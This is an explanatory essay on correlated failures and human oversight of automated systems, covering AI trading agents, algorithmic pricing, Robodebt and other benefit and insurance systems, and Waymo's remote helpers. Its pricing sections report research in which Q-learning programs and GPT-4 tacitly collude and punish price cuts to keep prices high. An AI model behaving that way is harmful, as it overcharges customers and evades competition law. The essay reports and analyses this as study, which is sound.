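If 100 traders typically make errors of 10%, with a correlation of 0.1, their average is off by about 3.3%. If better traders replace them, with errors of only 6% but a correlation of 0.6, the average is off by about 4.7%, so the market price becomes less accurate even though each trader has improved a lot. Adding more traders of the same kind barely helps, because they make the same mistakes. This is a correlated failure, like a fault that stops every car in a driverless fleet at once.

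This is compatible with Anand and colleagues' finding that language models disagreed, because the models split only in the range where theory gave no single answer. They acted alike when the fund was clearly weak or strong. Real markets give traders plenty of news to respond to, so similar responses may be more common than disagreement. How common depends on how many firms use the same few models with similar instructions, which simulations can't establish.

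### Forecasts from central banks

Central bankers have become more worried about AI trading agents, mostly because of what they expect the agents to do. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

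The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden gave a similar forecast in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026). She said that agents responding alike to the same triggers could make markets more volatile under stress. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, and thought that keeping a human in the loop for every action would probably be unrealistic. She also said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

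The Bank made the same point in its stability assessment of November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it said agents might speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave institutions less time to respond, even if every agent works as intended. The committee thought the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited. A survey the Bank published with the UK's financial conduct regulator supports that. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that there were only 105 such firms and that they don't represent the whole sector.

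US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned on 16 November 2026 of herding and of self-learning programs that manipulate markets. He added that agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs, according to CNA. In the Fed's latest survey of its market contacts, 87% saw AI as a notable risk to the financial system. Their concerns included cyberattacks, complicated AI-related financing and a slowdown in AI earnings that sets off a broad fall in share prices, so the figure is poor evidence that they share Barr's worry about trading.

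Barr's bank-run scenario could happen even if every agent judges well. If a bank is in trouble, an agent that moves its customer's savings within seconds is serving that customer well. But when thousands of agents do this together, the bank has less time to find cash or reassure people. In Anand and colleagues' simulation, language models kept their money in strong funds, which is somewhat reassuring about healthy banks, but all of them withdrew from weak ones.

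The Bank of England is trying to test these forecasts before they play out in real markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge of a "wait-and-see" approach and described planned tests for herding. One project, Logos, puts AI portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out which design features make them herd.

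### How programs learn to keep prices high

The other unwanted result can occur without a crash. The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues. Two Q-learning programs sold competing products in a simulated market, setting their prices at the same time in each round. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

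Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round. That made 225 possible situations (15 × 15), and the program kept a score for each price in each of them. After every round it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

*new score* = (1 − *α*) × *old score* + *α* × (*profit this round* + *δ* × *best score in the new situation*)

Here *α* (0.15 in the main example) is the weight given to the latest result, and *δ* (0.95) is how much a unit of profit counts if it comes one round later. The term with *δ* lets the program account for how its current price affects what its rival does next. The program usually charged the price with the highest score, but sometimes it picked one at random to test it. These trials became rarer as the experiment went on.

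To judge the outcome, the researchers compared the programs' profits with two benchmarks, the profit when each seller competes for itself and the profit when both act like a single monopolist:

*profit index* = (achieved profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

On an index where 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel, two programs usually scored between 0.7 and 0.9. In the main example the score was 0.85, and it fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

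The index somewhat overstates the price increase, because profit changes little as sellers approach the monopoly price. In the simulated market, each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92. Two sellers who both charged about 1.77 would score 0.85, though their price would be only about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Customers would still pay a fifth more than under competition.

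The programs might have charged high prices because they had learned to coordinate, or just because they were bad at competing. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices rose to roughly where they had been. This kind of retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable. For example, a seller that earns 10 a round at the high price might earn 15 in the round when it cuts its price, then 5 in each of the next two rounds while its rival retaliates, for a total of 25 instead of 30. Prices were also lower when the programs valued future profits less, as one would expect if the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high.

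The programs in the fund and the shop were all Q-learners. Anand and colleagues point out that the pricing programs settled on an outcome that was good for both of them, whereas the investors got stuck in one that was bad for all. The pricing outcome hurt customers, who had no program in the experiment.

### How well the experiment carries over

Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on stable strategies. A shop that changed its prices every minute would need more than a year and a half to complete 850,000 rounds, and one that changed them daily would need over 2,300 years. During that time, demand, costs and competitors would have changed, and the random trials would have lost money. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues raised this as a central objection in a 2022 critique of Q-learning as a model of real pricing.

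Calvano and colleagues suggested that firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but a program trained against one rival may not cooperate with another. Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues tested this in 2022 and found that separately trained programs consistently failed to keep prices high when they met. The programs still coordinated if the researchers restricted them to simpler strategies, which stopped them from adapting too closely to their training partners.

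The learning rule also affects prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes let programs update the scores of prices they hadn't charged, by working out what each would have earned. Prices then fell to near the competitive level. A program that learns only from prices it has tried is slower to discover that undercutting is profitable, for much the same reason that the simulated investors never went back to the fund.

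Prices can rise even when the programs don't learn. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied online sellers of allergy medicine, some of which could change prices hourly and others only weekly. A slow seller gains little by cutting its price if a fast rival's program will match or beat it within the hour, so it may keep its price high. In their model, simple rules for reacting to rivals' prices raise prices even when the sellers don't collude. The marketplace seller described earlier, who stays one percent below the cheapest rival, uses such a rule.

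### Petrol stations in Germany

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues looked for the effect in a real market. German petrol stations must report their price changes to the authorities, and pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them around 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought it, so they treated a station as an adopter if it suddenly did at least two of three things at about the same time. These were changing prices more often, changing them by different amounts, and responding more quickly to a rival's change.

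In the 2020 version of the study, adopters' profit margins rose by 9% on average, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software and didn't change when only one did. The increase started about a year after the second station adopted, which might be how long the programs took to learn. The version published in 2024 has the same main conclusion.

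The comparison with isolated stations is the strongest part of the evidence. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations with no local rival, and they didn't. But the researchers might have counted a station as an adopter when it changed its prices more often for some other reason. Stations also choose whether to buy software, perhaps when they expect business to improve, so the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict its own. That helps only if the brands' decisions had no other connection to local margins. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the programs punish price cuts as Calvano's did.

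### RealPage and American rents

The US company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that it collected private data from competing landlords, such as actual rents and lease terms, and used the data to recommend rents to all of them. Landlords could let the software accept its recommendations automatically. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to reject the recommendations and often did.

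The evidence on rents is mixed. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using such software raised rents faster in good times but also cut them faster in bad times, which kept more flats occupied. Good pricing software should do this. They also found signs of coordination, which they estimated cost tenants about $25 a month per flat. In December 2024 the White House's economic advisers put the average cost at $70. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination, and the gap between them gives a fair idea of the uncertainty.

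In November 2025, years after RealPage's rent-setting software had spread, the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar the company from training its models on private data less than a year old and would restrict the automatic acceptance of recommendations. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and would pay no federal fine. New York had already passed a law against rent-setting software that coordinates landlords' prices.

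RealPage was easier to challenge under competition law than Calvano's programs would be. Its landlords had all signed contracts with the same company and sent it their data, so the authorities could point to something people had agreed to do. US competition law mainly forbids agreements between competitors, and a high price that firms reach independently is usually legal. If the pricing programs of two petrol stations learned separately to avoid a price war, the owners may have agreed to nothing and may not know why their margins improved.

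### Language models that set prices

One of the main objections to the earlier experiments, that they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, doesn't apply to language models. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, set prices in a market much like Calvano's. Before each decision, the model received recent prices and profits and its own earlier notes. In 300-round experiments, pairs of models reached prices well above the competitive level, though their instructions never mentioned coordination.

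Small differences in those instructions had large effects. In one version, the researchers told the models to focus on long-term profit and do nothing to undermine it. In another, they added that undercutting a rival tends to bring in more sales. A shop owner might give a new employee either instruction, but prices were higher with the first. The models' written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars. When the researchers added that worry to the plans, the models set higher prices, so the written reasoning seems to have somewhat influenced their pricing.

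Anand and colleagues add that language models may not need repeated dealings to coordinate. In their simulation of fund investors, models that received similar private information coordinated in a single round, with no chance to learn about each other. This finding may not apply to prices, because a shop gains more from undercutting its rivals than an investor gains from leaving a fund while others stay.

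These experiments leave out much of a real market, including new competitors, customers who shop around and managers who care about market share. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Newer models may be better at sustaining high prices, or they may refuse to if their developers have trained them to respect competition law. Developers would find it easier to stop a model from writing to a rival to propose a price than from deciding, as many human shopkeepers do, that starting a price war would be a mistake.

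## Automated decisions about benefits and insurance claims

Software can harm many people even if it doesn't learn or react to other software. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a simple calculation to unlawfully demand money from more than 400,000 people who had received welfare payments. Government lawyers had warned about the method before the scheme began, and ministers could have ended it at any time.

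### Robodebt

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight because the law based each fortnight's payment on what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. Under the scheme Australians came to call Robodebt, the welfare department spread each person's annual income from the tax office evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had declared, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. If the two didn't match, the department could demand repayment.

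Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits from January to June. Her earnings total A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 that fortnight.

| January to June | What happened | What averaging assumes |
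|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpaid in 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Suppose a colleague with the same job claimed benefits from July to December, while he was working, and hid his wages. He really was overpaid, by A$6,500. But his annual income is the same as hers, so averaging gives him the same debt of A$5,850. Both debts are wrong, and averaging doesn't distinguish an honest claimant from one who hid wages.

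Averaging works only for people who earn about the same all year, so it was least accurate for the people it was meant to assess. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't work regular full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven incomes, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

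Before Robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for pay records. The new system sent as many as 20,000 letters a week, and the department largely stopped asking for them. Recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department had the power to obtain these documents itself.

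The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. In her preface, reprinted in part in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), commissioner Catherine Holmes called the method "patently unreliable" and remarked on how little interest there seemed to have been in whether the scheme was legal.

The warnings had started by 2014, when lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government didn't appeal and kept using the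 method for everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the debts were probably unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft.

The government stopped raising debts on averaging alone in November 2019, the month it conceded a Federal Court case. A judge later found that it had demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. In a 2020 settlement, it agreed to repay what it had collected, drop the remaining demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, or about A$280 per person. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry then uncovered new evidence, and that in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. That would bring total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. The inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

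Australian officials knew how to stop Robodebt and kept it running, so it was not an operational loss of control like Knight Capital's. Benefit recipients bore most of the harm and had no power to stop the system.

### Why silence doesn't show that a decision was right

A government that receives few appeals may conclude that its decisions are mostly correct. But people have to weigh the effort of an appeal against what they might get back. Leaving aside stress and pride, it is worth contesting a false debt only if:

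*chance of success × size of the debt > cost of contesting it*

Suppose someone would need several days to find old payslips, values that time at A$400, and thinks they have an even chance of getting a false debt cancelled. They will pay the debt if it is below A$800. Many people will also pay larger false debts, because they can't remember what they earned five years ago and assume that the government has better records.

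The burden of proof therefore determines what happens to cases that nobody pursues. If the department must prove a debt, a false one lapses unless an official finds evidence for it, but if the recipient must disprove it, the false debt stands unless the recipient acts. Software with the same error rate can do far more damage under the second rule, which also hides the damage because the department gets its money and hears nothing more.

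### Michigan and the Netherlands

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by comparing workers' claims with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes averaged earnings, in this case over the weeks of a quarter. When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that the worker no longer checked. If no answer arrived within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud by itself, so failing to reply had worse consequences than under Robodebt.

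The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the roughly two years when MiDAS worked this way. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. The error rate was 44% for another 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. Human involvement may have prevented many false accusations, but the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, so the cases they saw may have been clearer.

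The errors came partly from the software and partly from the agency's decision to treat a missing answer as evidence of guilt. The damage was large because Michigan law allowed penalties of up to four times the disputed sum. A worker falsely accused of taking $3,000 could owe $15,000, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, later reduced the penalties, and in 2022 agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

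Software played a smaller part in the Netherlands, where for years the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of misusing childcare benefits. From 2013 a program scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the program treated a foreign nationality as a sign of risk and gave officials no reason for a high score.

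The program helped choose whom to investigate, but officials and judges decided what happened next. Officials sometimes stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used. Until 2019, the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court read the law as all or nothing. A parent who received €10,000 and failed to prove a €500 contribution to the childcare bill could have to repay the full €10,000. A more accurate program would have sent fewer innocent families into this process, but the process would still have been unfair. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

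A person took part in every Dutch case and in more than a third of the Michigan ones, so the absence of people cannot be the only cause of the errors in either place.

### Cigna: a doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

American health insurers often promise that a doctor will decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Two lawsuits are about what the doctor has to do for the insurer to keep that promise.

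Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") process checks whether a test or treatment is one that Cigna covers for the patient's diagnosis. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that company doctors signed off rejections without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Patients who later sued allege that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken about 25,000 hours instead of 100.

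Cigna disputes this picture and describes PxDx as a simple tool for paying doctors faster. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, the company said it uses PxDx only for common, fairly inexpensive services that patients have already received, and that most patients pay nothing extra if it rejects the claim. These are real differences from Robodebt. If Cigna never covers a test for a certain diagnosis, having a doctor read the whole file may add little. But the main reason to promise a doctor's judgement is that a fixed list can't account for an unusual patient.

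In its formal reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an algorithm. In ordinary usage, a fixed rule for matching codes is a very simple algorithm. But the label matters less than whether the doctor or the list determines the outcome.

Cigna argued in court that it kept its promise because its medical directors were the ones who used PxDx to reject claims. In March 2025, a federal judge held that the wording of Cigna's plans didn't mean an algorithm could decide claims "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He also doubted that doctors could oversee anything in 1.2 seconds.

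When ruling at this stage, judges assume that a complaint's allegations are true, so nobody has yet proved the 1.2-second figure in court. The judge also found that PxDx hadn't reviewed the claims of three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after. He dismissed the patients' demands for benefits because they hadn't shown which terms of their plans covered the treatments. A patient may therefore have a good case that no doctor made the decision but still struggle to show that a doctor would have decided differently.

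The case is still open. Hoff (2026) reported on 30 October, in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, that the patients had asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. The two sides have proposed a timetable under which arguments over that request would continue until March 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

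### UnitedHealth: a prediction that sets the date

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nursing care for older patients after they leave hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after about 19 days because of a program called nH Predict, and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The program compares a patient with earlier patients in a database to estimate how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility.

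UnitedHealth denies that the program decides anything. The company states in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only its roughly 122 physician medical directors can refuse care, and that they don't rely on nH Predict when they do. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They use the program to plan patients' discharge and to help choose when to review whether a patient should stay.

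The last use could matter even if everything UnitedHealth says is true. A patient can lose cover only when somebody reviews the case, so a program that suggests an early review also gives the insurer an early chance to refuse cover. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the prediction had some of the real authority that Aghion and Tirole described, even though a doctor signed every refusal.

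The "90% error rate" that many reports attribute to nH Predict is, according to the complaint in the case, the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals, of which 180 succeeded and 20 failed. The true share of wrong refusals could then be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%, because nobody checked the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share is probably below 90%, but the complaint's figures aren't enough to work out how far below.

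The problem seems to extend beyond one program. According to the same newsletter, private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so the plans reversed at least 300,000 refusals. In appeals over nursing stays, patients won about 95% of the time overall and 97% of the time when naviHealth had processed the request. This small gap is only weak evidence that naviHealth's software did worse than other methods, though naviHealth's cases may make up much of the overall figure, which would hide some of the difference.

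The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its program, nH Predict, in 2019. This suggests the program increased refusals, but naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time, so stricter managers might explain the increase. The refusal rate also covers care in rehabilitation hospitals, where the court accepted that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict.

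Only the claims based on UnitedHealth's contracts remain, and they depend on its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The families argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that customers overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised review. They could win without proving that nH Predict was inaccurate. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the program works and whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It did not order the company to hand over the source code. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Elkins gives the families until 31 December 2026 to request a class action and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. No court has yet decided whether the program refused anyone care.

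### Laws that require a human

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person affected has explicitly agreed. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, that person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

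In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. This made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve the machine's output with a perfunctory click. By the same reasoning, a prediction that staff almost always follow might count as an automated decision.

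Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. High-risk systems include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The duties were due to apply to these benefits systems from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027.

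Robodebt might have escaped both the EU's AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule. Article 22 does cover simple software, but it lets a government authorise automated decisions by passing a law with suitable safeguards. PxDx might escape the AI Act for the same reason as Robodebt, and the Act's entry on health insurance mentions risk assessment and pricing but not claims.

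In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued, more basically, that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, overrule its good advice and can rarely tell the difference. Green concludes that requiring human oversight can make things worse, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty system by saying that somebody will catch its mistakes. If the overseer misses them, the agency can blame that person, who becomes what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

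The evidence on automation bias supports the first part of Green's argument, but the Michigan figures support it only partly, since the error rate was much lower where staff were involved. His argument also tends to obscure a benefit of promising a human decision, which the American lawsuits show. Patients can challenge Cigna and UnitedHealth in court largely because the companies promised that a doctor would decide. If the contracts had promised only "a decision", a patient would have had to prove that the software was wrong without having access to it.

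Green proposes that agencies justify a system before they use it. They would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review this justification before approving the system. Even a small test could have exposed the worst failures. At an error rate of 85%, a check of 20 of Michigan's automatic fraud findings would have turned up about 17 false ones. But reviewers need honest information. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that omitted the legal advice against averaging.

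### The case for automating these decisions

Caseworkers make many mistakes too, and theirs are harder to find. In a 2013 study of US disability insurance, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated that about 23% of applicants could be accepted or refused depending on which examiner handled the file. An applicant assigned to a strict examiner cannot tell. Human decisions are also slow. In 2024 Americans waited more than seven months on average for a first decision on disability benefits, and some had no income in the meantime. A program could apply the same rule to everyone within minutes.

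A program's mistakes are also easier to undo. Once the Australian government admitted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for the debts based on it and refund hundreds of thousands of people without asking each one to appeal. The Dutch government has had to reconstruct what officials did to each family and why, and was still doing so in 2025, more than four years after it resigned over the affair. But a refund doesn't restore a lost home or undo a bankruptcy, and somebody must first admit the mistake, which took more than four years in Australia.

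The advantage is greatest when mistakes are easy to correct and don't fall on people with little money. One way to achieve this is to let software approve claims but not refuse them, much as UnitedHealth says its care coordinators do. A mistaken approval costs the insurer or the taxpayer money they can usually afford to lose. A person with enough time to read the file would still have to decide each refusal, which would be expensive at 3.2 million refusals a year. Half an hour on each would take 1.6 million hours, or the full-time work of roughly 800 to 900 people. The private Medicare plans in the United States could together bear that cost.

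## Driverless taxis and their remote human helpers

A driverless taxi's software does the driving and asks a person for advice when it can't tell what to do. A few people can then look after many cars, and nobody has to sit watching a machine that rarely fails, as the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe had to. The arrangement works as long as the cars don't all need help at the same time.

### Remote advice and remote driving

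Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US driverless taxi service, has its software treat a junction where the traffic lights have lost power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If the software can't determine whether to go, the car waits while it sends a question to a remote helper. The software can use or reject the helper's advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), helpers don't continuously monitor any car.

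A remote driver steers and brakes over a video link, so even a short delay could cause a crash. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Such delays hardly matter when a stationary car is waiting for advice, but the time until somebody answers matters a great deal. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based response team at Waymo could move a stopped car. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

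A helper's advice can still determine what a car does. The NTSB found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a helper gave the car incorrect information. If the software nearly always accepts such advice, the helper has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, even though the helper can't steer the car.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Outsiders can't judge whether that is enough, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their helpers step in.

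### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours Waymo's driverless cars coped. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asked a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to cross, and at about 5 pm these requests rose far above their usual level. Helpers answered late, and cars stood at junctions, some in the middle, until Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

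Waymo at first treated the number of stoppages as confidential. On 30 January, Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This fits the figures from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, which counted at least 63 retrievals. SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it apparently mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

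The number of these stops is a poor measure of the harm. It includes cars held up by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals, and a one-hour stop counts the same as a two-minute one. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The streets would have been jammed even without driverless cars, and officials had advised residents to stay home, so nobody knows how much congestion Waymo added.

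Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. A single car that waits a minute for confirmation loses little time and may avoid a crash. But when hundreds of cars in the same district do this on the same evening, they can block the streets.

### Why a reserve of helpers runs out

The average number of helpers busy at any moment is:

*number of cars × minutes of help per request ÷ minutes between requests*

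If a company has 1,000 cars and each needs one minute of help every two hours, about 8 helpers are busy on average (1,000 ÷ 120). If a blackout makes each car need that minute of help every five minutes, the average rises to 200 (1,000 ÷ 5).

A careful company would employ more than eight helpers, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. With 17, less than 1% of requests would have to wait, provided the cars run into trouble independently. But during the blackout, 17 helpers can answer only 17 requests a minute, and the queue grows until most of the fleet is in it. If the blackout lasts, each car gets an answer about once every 59 minutes (1,000 ÷ 17) and spends about 54 of those minutes waiting, so more than 900 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment.

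The company would find little warning of such an evening in its records. If one evening in every 1,000 is like this, the average number of busy helpers rises only from 8.3 to 8.5. Chance alone would practically never produce 200 requests a minute, but a power cut does because it affects every car in the same way. This is a correlated failure, and it can happen without a chain reaction like the one between trading programs in May 2010.

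The event that disrupts the taxis can also disable their backup. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and Waymo's own facilities had lost power by about 3 pm. Two backups that each fail on one day in 100 will both fail on one day in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but on one day in 100 if the same power cuts cause all the failures.

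Paying 200 helpers to be ready for one evening in 1,000 would cost almost 12 times as much as paying 17. It is cheaper to reduce the number of requests. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context, so they send fewer requests. It also has an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. In the invented fleet, stretching the gap between requests from five minutes to an hour would cut the average need from 200 helpers to 17. However, people would then check fewer of the crossings, so more would depend on the software being right.

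These changes deal mainly with blackouts, but an earthquake or a wildfire may be the next event to stop many cars at once. A more general remedy is to make cars move out of the way when they can't continue. Engineers call the state a car should reach in that case a *minimal risk condition*. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the industry standard needs a minimum requirement for it, and in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* he treats the San Francisco stoppages as proof.

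California approved new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and that officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. During the blackout, Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case. To meet the 30-second limit in another blackout, companies will need some staff who don't also handle requests from the cars.

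### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Remote help is also useless if the software doesn't recognise that it needs any. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep and slowed, but drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo that same day restricted where and when its cars could drive near flood-prone fast roads, then recalled 3,791 vehicles. The recall is a formal notice of a defect. Waymo owns the cars and can correct the defect through software and maps without calling them in.

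NHTSA's report estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Human drivers also misjudge floods, but not all in the same way. However, shared software let Waymo apply the temporary restriction to the whole fleet within a day, whereas motorists don't learn from a stranger's narrow escape. The restriction didn't fully solve the problem, and in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

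Waymo has found it harder to keep its taxis out of closed freeway lanes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six incidents in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area in April and May 2026. One passenger said police chased his taxi after it sped through roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June. It later resumed freeway driving.

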